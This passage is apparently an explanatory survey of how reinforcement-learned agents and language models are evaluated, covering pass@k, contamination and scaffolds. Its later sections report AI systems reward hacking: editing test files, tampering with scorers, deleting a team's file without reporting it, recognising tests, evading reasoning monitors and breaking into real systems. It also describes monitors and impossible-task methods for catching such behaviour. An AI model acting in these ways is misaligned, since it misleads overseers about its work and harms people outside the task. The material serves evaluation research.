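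One objection is that the theorem concerns the policy as a whole, not how the network works. A table listing the best action for every history and goal would satisfy it without making any predictions. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Their method can also miss knowledge if an agent has a good model but plans badly with it. A probe might find the model in that case.

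Another objection is that the theorem assumes a very capable agent, so it doesn't cover an Atari agent that has learned to pursue only one game's score. Richens and colleagues point out that the proof needs success on only a small set of fairly simple goals, though those goals still require the agent to weigh up long sequences of events. The original theorem also assumes that the agent observes the full state and doesn't act randomly. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops both assumptions and reduces how general the agent has to be.

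### Does the Sokoban agent really plan?

Whether the agent plans depends partly on the definition of planning. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues distinguished having a plan from searching for one. They defined search as generating several candidate plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the best. They found strong evidence of a plan but little evidence of search. For instance, they could not find a stored value for each plan, and the levels where waiting helped the agent were not the ones where a standard search algorithm had to do the most work.

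The 2025 study by Taufeeque and colleagues found two routes active at once and a mechanism that chose between them, which is closer to search. The researchers argue that a route's strength works somewhat like an estimate of its value, but it does not include the penalty for each step. The agent usually takes the shorter route because its two ends meet sooner, and the researchers could exploit this to make the agent take the longer one. This would be hard to discover from ordinary play, where the agent appears to prefer short routes.

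"Planning" therefore describes what happens inside this agent's network as well as how the agent behaves. The network forms routes before the agent moves and changes them when they hit obstacles. When researchers edit these routes, the agent's behaviour changes too. But the agent does not necessarily consider every option or compare options as a conventional planning program would.

It is less clear how far these findings apply to other agents. The Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied has only 1.29 million parameters, and its layers have the same grid layout as the board, which makes a plan easy to store and find. The three Sokoban studies also share an author, so they are not fully independent.

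Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a more ordinary network that also played Sokoban. They found little evidence of the step-direction concept that had worked in Sokoban when they looked for it in Mini PacMan, where ghosts chase the player. Probes did better when they predicted only the next 16 steps, but the researchers reported no edits in that game. They leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

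Larger networks are harder to explain in the same detail. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) note that a detailed analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, gives explanations that hold only for individual prompts, while the Sokoban filters work the same way on every board. The probes of AlphaZero can detect human chess concepts in its network, but they don't show which of those concepts the program uses to choose a move.

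## Measuring what reinforcement learning adds to a language model

An Atari agent usually starts with random weights, so everything it can do comes from reinforcement learning. A language model has learned from large amounts of text, including solved mathematics problems and working programs, before reinforcement learning begins, so a high score afterwards could come from either stage. To separate the two stages' effects, researchers test the model before and after reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, and ask whether it gained a new ability or became more reliable at one it already had.

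The version that enters reinforcement learning is the *base model*. It writes a group of answers to each problem, and a checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO, a popular algorithm for this kind of training, then compares each answer with its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this happens mostly on problems the model can't yet solve, where a new ability would matter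 most.

### One attempt or many

Researchers compare the two versions with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. Making only k attempts gives a noisy estimate, so they make a larger number n, count the correct ones c, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct attempt. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

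If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, pass@1 is 1 − 8/10 = 0.20. Of the 252 ways to choose five attempts, 56 miss both correct ones, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252 ≈ 0.78. Treating 0.2 as the true success rate would give 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67, but this method underestimates pass@5 on average.

A trained model can score higher than its base model when each problem is attempted once (k = 1) but lower when k is large. For example, a base model might solve each of two test problems in 10% of attempts, and training might raise that rate to 90% on the first problem and lower it to zero on the second. The trained model then averages 45% at k = 1, compared with 10% for the base model. With enough attempts, though, the base model will almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model can solve only the first.

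| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.999 | 0.50 |

The trained model is far better for someone who needs a right answer on the first attempt, but it can no longer solve a problem that the base model sometimes solved.

### The base model catches up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family, on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt (k = 1), but the base models usually overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics and science test, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points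 ahead at k = 128.

In a more controlled experiment, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection. They tested it on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
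| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 hardly changed. On Omni-MATH, the next 300 steps raised pass@1 by about 3 points and lowered pass@256 by about 4. The base model did not always lead, though, as three of the six algorithms that the team compared finished very slightly above it in pass@256 on the new Omni-MATH problems.

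Yue and colleagues also found that, of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, a Qwen2.5-7B base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. But a model that had learned from a stronger model's written solutions, a method called *distillation*, beat its base model at every k. This is a useful control because it shows that pass@k can detect a wider range of ability when there is one.

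### Lucky answers and longer training

One objection is that a large k lets a model succeed by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the working behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model solved. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. These checks covered few problems, but they make it unlikely that guessing explains the whole pattern.

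In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. If one of the two correct answers in the earlier example had faulty reasoning, pass@5 would fall from 0.78 to 0.50. In Yue and colleagues' tests, the trained model DAPO-Qwen-32B had lost its lead over its base model at large k. Under this stricter rule, it beat the base model at every k up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The advantage was less clear on two easier tests and absent on Minerva.

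Under the stricter rule, a language model judges the reasoning, and at k = 1,024 one mistaken approval is enough for a problem to count as solved. Wen and colleagues had the judge check each solution several times and confirmed some of its verdicts by hand. Their result is good evidence that training made sound reasoning more common on hard competition problems, but it comes from only two AIME tests, which give limited support for a general claim.

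Another objection is that researchers stop training too early. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, argue that training first narrows what a model can solve and later widens it. In their analysis, the expected change in a choice's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) is proportional to how often the model already makes that choice. The score of a rare but better choice therefore hardly changes while the model still favours a common, fairly good one. Once the common choice dominates, its score grows more slowly, and the rare one can become more likely when the model happens to try it. This can work only if the rare choice earns more reward, so it does not help on problems where the common choice always succeeds.

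*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives some support to both sides. Restarting a run that seemed to have levelled off and continuing for 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. In a separate test of 29 GSM8K problems that a model answered correctly only after reinforcement learning, the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

Changing the training signal can matter more than extending the training. Cai and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points across five models. Their own method, which first shows the model a teacher's solutions to a few problems near the limit of its ability, raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models. Part of this gain may be distillation, because a teacher supplied the new reasoning.

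In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a small model trained without a teacher, but with rewards for partial progress, learned to produce a target output nearly 50% of the time, up from about 0.5%. Training failed when only complete success was rewarded. Whether this counts as a new ability depends on k, the number of attempts the base model is allowed. At a success rate of 0.5%, the base model would have a 72% chance of producing the output at least once in 256 attempts.

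### When a task takes many steps

Ability is harder to distinguish from reliability in agents that use tools. Suppose a task has 100 steps and the base model gets each one right 90% of the time. It will complete the task about once in 38,000 attempts, so an evaluator who makes 1,024 attempts will probably never see it finish, even though it can do every step. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate per step to 99%, the model will complete the task 37% of the time.

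In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that trained agents kept their lead as the number of attempts grew, unlike most of Yue and colleagues' models. They then limited the number of turns (exchanges with the environment). The table shows pass@8 for Qwen3-4B before and after training with GRPO.

| Task | Quarter of the turns: base | Quarter of the turns: trained | All turns: base | All turns: trained |
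|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a frozen lake | 30.3% | 28.7% | 61.6% | 72.4% |
| Programming | 34.0% | 29.2% | 48.3% | 59.0% |
| Calling software tools | 3.0% | 2.5% | 26.4% | 30.2% |
| Querying a database | 23.1% | 23.1% | 33.5% | 46.0% |

To learn why the lead depended on having enough turns, the team put the trained and base models in identical situations and sampled 16 actions from each. The trained model's actions were better on average in only 46.8% of programming situations and 42.8% of lake situations. After the team inserted a mistake, these figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. Training had mainly improved recovery from errors, which takes extra turns and helps little when an error can't be undone. When Zhu and colleagues varied the turn limit during training, the trained model beat the base model on all four tasks even with a quarter of the turns.

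*KARL* (2026) reports that a trained search agent did better with two attempts than its base model did with sixteen. That is a large gain in reliability, but sixteen attempts may be too few to show what the base model can do. A model that solves a task on 17% of attempts has about a 5% chance of failing sixteen times in a row.

These results don't establish a limit for the strongest models of late 2026. Yue and colleagues studied models with at most 32 billion parameters that mostly answered in one turn, and their own training runs lasted no more than 450 steps. They suggested that larger-scale training and repeated interaction with an environment might change the result. Companies generally don't release versions of the leading closed models from before reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison on those models.

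### Gains from random rewards

Even a large gain in pass@1 may have little to do with the rewards. In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that some models improved when the rewards were random or favoured wrong answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment on MATH-500. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers clearly raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or made it worse.

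One suspected cause is *contamination*, meaning that test problems or their solutions were in the model's earlier training data. Reinforcement learning might then make the model better at recalling answers. Contamination is hard to rule out when a developer doesn't publish the full training data. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also studied random rewards with a Qwen2.5-Math model, but used training problems that did not appear in the model's listed sources.

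In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by generating new arithmetic questions. They used two checkpoints of the open model OLMo-2, from just before and just after its developers switched to more carefully chosen training text. They trained both checkpoints on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, 16 times each. When the earlier checkpoint had written the answers, it gained 0.6 points on average and the later checkpoint gained 4.5. One run of the later checkpoint went from 13.5% to 80.0%, so reporting only the best run would be very misleading.

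Mao and colleagues then replaced the training questions with random text. When the prompt still included the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real questions. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. The rewards contained no information about correct answers, so these gains must have come from skills the model already had. A copy trained with random rewards is therefore a useful control for any claim about what a model learned from correct rewards.

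The score before training can be misleading too. Yue and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-7B at 34.5% on MATH-500 before training, but a survey by Gupta and Joshi (2026), *Checking the Checkers*, cites another study in which the same model started at 4.8%. The model reached about 75% in both studies, so the apparent gain was 41 points in one and 71 in the other. Differences in prompts and answer formats are a likely reason. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that Qwen's official chat template sharply lowered the base models' scores. Scores also depend on the checker. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were equivalent to the correct one but written differently. Part of a gain may therefore come from learning the format that the checker accepts.

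Hochlehnert and colleagues argued in 2025 that many reported gains were no larger than the variation caused by random seeds and evaluation settings. This is likely on small tests such as AIME, where each problem is worth 3.3 points. *What Broke & Why* reports that reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. Those pass@64 scores match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, so the apparent loss of ability may come from a single problem.

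### Training on the test

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, checked how much it matters to hold test problems back, as evaluators do with game levels. They trained one copy of a model on the training problems and another on the test problems, then compared both on the test:

gap = (score after training on the test − score after normal training) / score after training on the test

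The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Test | Before training | Trained on training problems | Trained on test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| GSM8K | 88.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% |
| HeadQA (healthcare questions) | 52.2% | 75.2% | 75.6% |

With reinforcement learning, training on the test problems gave almost no advantage over normal training. It did help when the model learned by imitating written solutions, where the MATH score was 64.2% after training on the test and 42.0% after normal training. Chen and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks can no longer separate better methods from worse ones. However, a model that had learned to generalise would also show no gap between the two scores. Training on a tenth of the MATH training problems was enough to score 73.6%, which suggests that training mostly brought out a skill the model already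 had.

Their stress tests are more informative. In one, they trained a model on 2,000 similar problems and tested it on five groups of 80 problems, each less similar in content to the training problems than the last. Its gain over the untrained model shrank from 7.25 points on the closest group to 1.25 on the fourth, and became a loss of 2.5 on the fifth. That loss amounts to only two problems, so the steady decline is stronger evidence than the loss itself.

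Another test changed a rule of mathematics. If addition comes before multiplication, for example, 2 + 3 × 4 equals 20 instead of 14. The trained 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% on altered ones, and in one example it did not apply the new rule at all. The published comparison covers only trained models, so it can't show whether reinforcement learning caused this weakness.

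### How the scaffold changes the score

When comparing a base model with its trained version as agents, both also need the same scaffold, because the scaffold can affect the score as much as the choice of model. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on 20 new text games with hidden rules, some of them deliberately odd. In one game, a player earns a promotion by stealing a colleague's lunch, not by working hard. Agents play each game five or ten times and can use what happened in earlier episodes, but their weights stay fixed. The table gives average scores out of 100.

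| Model | No memory between episodes | Full history in the prompt | OpenCode, a coding scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.6 | 48.2 | 53.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 31.9 | 48.0 | 50.2 |

Changing the scaffold moved each model's score by about 17 or 18 points, while the two models' scores never differed by more than 5 points. With the full history, Kimi K3 even had the higher peak score, 63.3 against 60.9.

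The games also measure learning separately from overall performance. Among eleven models in OpenCode, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score, 61.0, but Qwen 3.8 Max improved most between its early and late episodes, by 25.2 points. Because the rules were new, this improvement is better evidence of learning from experience than progress on a familiar task would be. The best human player had a peak score of 84.3, compared with 80.1 for the best agent. But Li and colleagues chose that player for the peak score, and the player's average, 53.5, was lower than Claude Opus 5.5's.

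Scaffolds also limit how far evaluators can shorten an expensive test. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) tried to predict full results on eight benchmarks from a subset of their tasks. The simplest rule that worked well was to keep only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had passed, since a task that every agent passes or fails doesn't show which agents are better. This cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70%.

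The subsets still ranked agents well when those agents used a scaffold that wasn't used to choose the tasks. The best selection method put about 90% of pairs in the right order. Predictions of scores were much worse, explaining 65% of the variation between agents compared with 90% under easier conditions. A shortened test may be good enough for a leaderboard, but it is riskier for measuring how many points reinforcement learning added. Models can also change order between scaffolds, as the peak scores of Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5 show, and Ndzomga's result doesn't contradict this.

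Testing an agent in environments built by other people can show whether it learned skills that work outside its training environment. In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained GLM 4.6 on 1,000 customer-support tasks in a simulated computer-parts shop. The model's pass rate on 150 held-out tasks rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. It also gained 4.5 to 7.4 points on three outside benchmarks, which is stronger evidence of general improvement than the gain on the held-out tasks. The researchers work for Surge AI, the company that built the training environment, so an independent replication would be valuable.

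### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

SWE-bench Verified gives agents real bug reports from open-source software projects and runs tests on the code they write. It was long a standard measure of programming agents. OpenAI declared in February 2026 that the benchmark was no longer useful, according to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had encountered some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

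Faulty tests matter more as agents improve. Suppose that 10 of every 100 tasks have tests that reject any reasonable solution. These tasks hardly affect a comparison between agents that score around 30%. But an agent that solves every task properly scores 90%, so one that scores 95% must have passed some of the faulty tests another way, perhaps by reproducing the project's original fix from its training data. Above 90%, a higher score may be a sign of contamination.

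Some tests are also too lenient. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which an automated attacker looked for patches that were known to be wrong but still passed the tests. It found one for 28.5% of the sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks, and for 18.4% when it had only one attempt per task.

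## Detecting high scores earned without doing the task

A wrong patch may pass a lenient test by luck. Reinforcement learning makes regular false passes more likely, because it strengthens whatever behavior passes the grader. *Reward hacking* means earning reward or a passing grade without doing what the task's designers intended. The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin had learned the wrong goal even though the reward was correct, so they lost reward when the coin moved. An agent that hacks its reward keeps earning it, so evaluators can't find the problem by looking for low scores.

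### Reward, score and intended outcome

Suppose a company trains an agent to fix software bugs. The *reward* is 1 if the project's tests pass, the *benchmark score* is the share of bug reports for which the tests pass, and the *intended outcome* is working software. An agent that deletes the failing test gets the reward and raises the score, but the bug is still there. Evaluators can't detect this from the score because it relies on the same check as the reward.

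*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes a well-known early example. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players earn points by hitting targets along the course, and the researchers had assumed that an agent with a high score would be racing well. Their agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but its average score was about 20% higher than that of human players.

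In 2018, Chrabaszcz and colleagues found an agent exploiting a bug in the Atari game Q\*bert. They had trained it with an evolutionary method that, like reinforcement learning, favours policies with higher scores. After finishing the first level, the agent hopped around seemingly at random. For reasons the researchers could not explain, the game stayed on that level, the platforms blinked and the score climbed to nearly a million, a human-normalised score of about 75. A reader who saw only this number would have thought the agent played Q\*bert extremely well.

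### A second measure kept out of training

One way to detect reward hacking is to measure the intended outcome separately from the reward. The evaluator chooses a measure that is not used in training, records it alongside the reward at several checkpoints, and investigates if the reward rises while the second measure falls. In CoastRunners, tracking the share of races finished would have been enough to detect the reward hacking.

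Pan and colleagues used this approach in 2022 to study how reward hacking changes as agents become more capable. They trained agents on a flawed "proxy" reward in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and blood-sugar control, and in an Atari game, and tracked a "true" reward separately. They varied network size, training time and how finely the agents could observe and act. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In some cases the true reward dropped abruptly once agents passed a certain ability level, so tests on weaker agents would not have predicted the drop.

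In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway, and the proxy reward was the average speed of all cars. Suppose nine cars are travelling at 30 metres per second. If a tenth joins and all ten slow to 25, the average is 25. If the tenth car stops on the slip road instead, the average is (9 × 30 + 0)/10 = 27. Smaller networks let the car merge, while larger ones learned to stop it. The average journey time, the true measure, got worse because the stopped car never arrived.

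This method misses any hack that also raises the score on the second measure. A good second measure often takes a lot of time or money to apply, since designers would probably have used it as the reward otherwise. The method also gives false alarms when the two measures diverge for reasons other than hacking, such as chance variation or a sensible tradeoff. For example, a bug-fixing agent might pass more tests with code that runs slightly slower.

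### Hidden tests and visible tests

For programming tasks, the second measure can be a set of tests that the agent never sees. The evaluator gives the agent only the visible tests, runs both sets on the finished program, and examines programs that pass the visible tests but fail the hidden ones. For example, if a function should double a number, the visible tests might check that 2 gives 4 and 5 gives 10. A program that stores only those two answers passes these tests but fails a hidden test that checks whether 7 gives 14.

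A genuine attempt at the task can also fail hidden tests, for example because it doesn't handle negative numbers. A gap between visible and hidden test results is therefore a reason to read the code, but it doesn't prove that the agent cheated.

Hidden tests also miss agents that copy a correct solution instead of working it out, because the copied solution passes them. The US standards agency NIST describes agents on SWE-bench Verified that found information about later versions of the code in the project's history. It also reports that when Scale AI, an evaluation company, blocked access to a website that hosted many benchmarks, models' performance fell by about 15%.

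In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) put programming problems in an environment where cheating was easy. They tried to detect cheating with hidden tests, a language model judge, and a check for edits to the test files, and compared all three with human review. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and hidden tests added very little.

### Reading the episodes

Evaluators can also review what the agent did. A few seconds of video would have shown that the boat was circling. For a language-model agent, evaluators can read a transcript of its commands, the results and often its written reasoning.

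*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the non-profit evaluator METR, reports how often OpenAI's o3 hacked the reward on two sets of tasks. On HCAST, a large set of software tasks, o3 did so in 0.7% of runs, though METR says it may have missed some cases. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, o3 did so in about 30% of runs, including every run of one task. In one case, a model tampered with the function that measured how long its program took. METR suggests that hacking was more common on RE-Bench because the model could see the entire scoring function, but the tasks may also have been harder, and the scaffolds differed.

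Reading thousands of transcripts takes a long time, so evaluators often use a language model to monitor them for cheating. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, counts it as cheating when a model goes outside the task's scope or does something the rules explicitly forbid. Its monitor reads the whole transcript and labels both individual actions and the run as a whole. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and used cases that people had already found to estimate how much cheating the monitor missed. AISI treats its published cheating rates as lower bounds.

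False alarms matter most when cheating is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs involve cheating, and a monitor flags 60% of the cheating runs and 2% of the honest ones. It flags 6 cheating runs and about 20 honest ones, so the apparent cheating rate is 2.6% when the true rate is 1%. If people check every flagged run, as NIST did for the successful cheating it reported, they can remove the false alarms. They will still miss the other 4 cheating runs unless they also read some of the runs the monitor didn't flag.

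Checking runs for cheating can change a benchmark result substantially. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports individual audits of 1,518 runs, in which 22 models each attempted 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. With ordinary instructions, the average pass rate was 41.5%, but it fell to 26.1% when only passes earned without cheating were counted. Some models had looked up published solutions. The lower figure may underestimate ability, because a model that cheated on a task might have solved it honestly. Instructions against cheating, including a threat of automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but a prompt of this kind increased it in four models.

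Sometimes the rules are too vague to tell whether an agent cheated. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra model was asked to show "your ability to play chess" against a strong program. Astra used a chess engine in all 20 games and never disclosed it. Hoang then defined the model's own ability as its own knowledge and reasoning. In five new games, Astra did not use the engine and lost. Five games are too few to estimate a precise rate, but the change is too large to be due to chance. The original wording could reasonably be read as allowing tools, although a user would still want to know that the model had used one.

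### Tasks that cannot be passed honestly

An evaluator can avoid judging intentions by setting tasks that no honest agent can pass. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, made such tasks from two existing programming benchmarks:

1. Take a task with a written description and a set of tests.
2. Change the tests to contradict the description. A "one-off" change alters one expected answer, such as asking for 3 where the description implies 2. A "conflicting" change keeps the right answer and adds a test that demands a different one.
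3. For tasks from real software projects, check that neither the project's own fix nor an empty patch passes. Discard the task if either does.
4. Tell the agent to follow the description and to stop and explain if a test is wrong. Let it submit up to ten times, and count any pass as cheating.

This produced 349 software-project tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 self-contained programming problems from LiveCodeBench, each in both versions. On the one-off versions, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% (three) of the LiveCodeBench ones. The next table shows how much GPT-5's cheating rate on the versions with conflicting tests depended on the instructions.

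| Tasks | Instructions | GPT-5's cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Looser | 92% |
| LiveCodeBench | Stop and explain if a test is wrong | 1% |
| Software projects | Looser | 66% |
| Software projects | Stop and explain if a test is wrong | 54% |
| Software projects | As above, with a way to end the task and call for a person | 9% |

The option to call for a person also cut o3's cheating rate from 49% to 12%, but it had much less effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. A cheating rate therefore depends on the instructions as well as the model. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, in line with Pan and colleagues' results. This was not true within every model family, as newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

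*Steering RL Training* objects that wrong tests may confuse a model about what it should do, so passing them might not be deliberate cheating. This has some force, because programmers often treat tests as the more reliable guide to what a program should do. It is less convincing when a model edits test files after being explicitly told not to, which made up more than 79% of the cheating by Claude models on the conflicting software-project tasks. Confusion also can't easily explain a program that detects a particular test and returns a special answer.

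Impossible tasks miss agents that cheat only when cheating is easier than a solution they could have found. Using them to measure cheating also leaves out failed attempts. Hiding the tests brought the cheating rate close to zero, but it also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks. Most of the few remaining passes seemed to come from programs written to handle many possible tests, so a pass on an impossible task is not always a cheat.

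Nearly every pass on these tasks is a known cheat, so the tasks are also useful for testing monitors. Two Claude models that read the transcripts caught 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks, but only 42–65% on the larger software projects. A monitor that works well on short programs may miss about half the cheating in realistic work.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) describes a related method that leaves the task solvable. The evaluator plants a loophole in the task, and software records whether the agent uses it. The result is clear without a human or model judge, but it covers only the planted loophole.

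### Cheating rates in late 2026

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of current models that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its score is the "share of runs in which the agent cheated", averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

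| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Faisal reports five repeats of each variant. If that means 125 runs per model, a rate of 0.8% is one run, and GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate on such tasks could plausibly be above 4%. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The ranking of the best models is therefore uncertain, but chance can't explain the gap between them and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

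These rates are not comparable with those from ImpossibleBench, where the tasks could not be completed honestly and deleting another team's file would not have counted toward the rate. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data. It pays for the public tests itself, although it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

How often a model cheats when it works alone may not predict how often it cheats in a team. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and could not see any teammates' work, 33% cheated. Among those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% did. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated. On new problems, of the agents that had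 earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not.

### When a model recognises the test

All these methods assume that a model behaves the same in tests as in ordinary use, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently. Suppose a model cheats in 1% of the runs it identifies as tests and 10% of the runs it identifies as real work. If it recognises 80% of an evaluator's tests, the measured rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%, less than a third of its rate in real work.

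To measure whether a model recognises tests, researchers can search its written reasoning for remarks that it may be in one, or show it transcripts and ask which came from tests. Neither method shows whether the suspicion affected what the model did, and a model may suspect a test without writing so. Researchers can check for an effect more directly by running the same task with and without signs of a test and comparing the behaviour. They can also look for a "this is a test" signal in the network's activations, change it and see whether the behaviour changes, as they did with the Sokoban agent's plans.

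OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports increased signs that GPT-6.2 Astra knew it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at getting past monitors that read its reasoning. Its low cheating rate on Gray Swan's tracker therefore doesn't show whether it cheats less than its competitors, recognises more of the tests, or both.

Believing that a situation is a test can also make an agent behave worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The evaluators had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

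The instructions explain some of this behaviour, because an attack inside a sealed simulation would have been part of the assignment. Anthropic still judged it misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. If the simulation had really been sealed, the test could have recorded the same actions as successful attacks without showing that the models would continue when there were signs of real victims.
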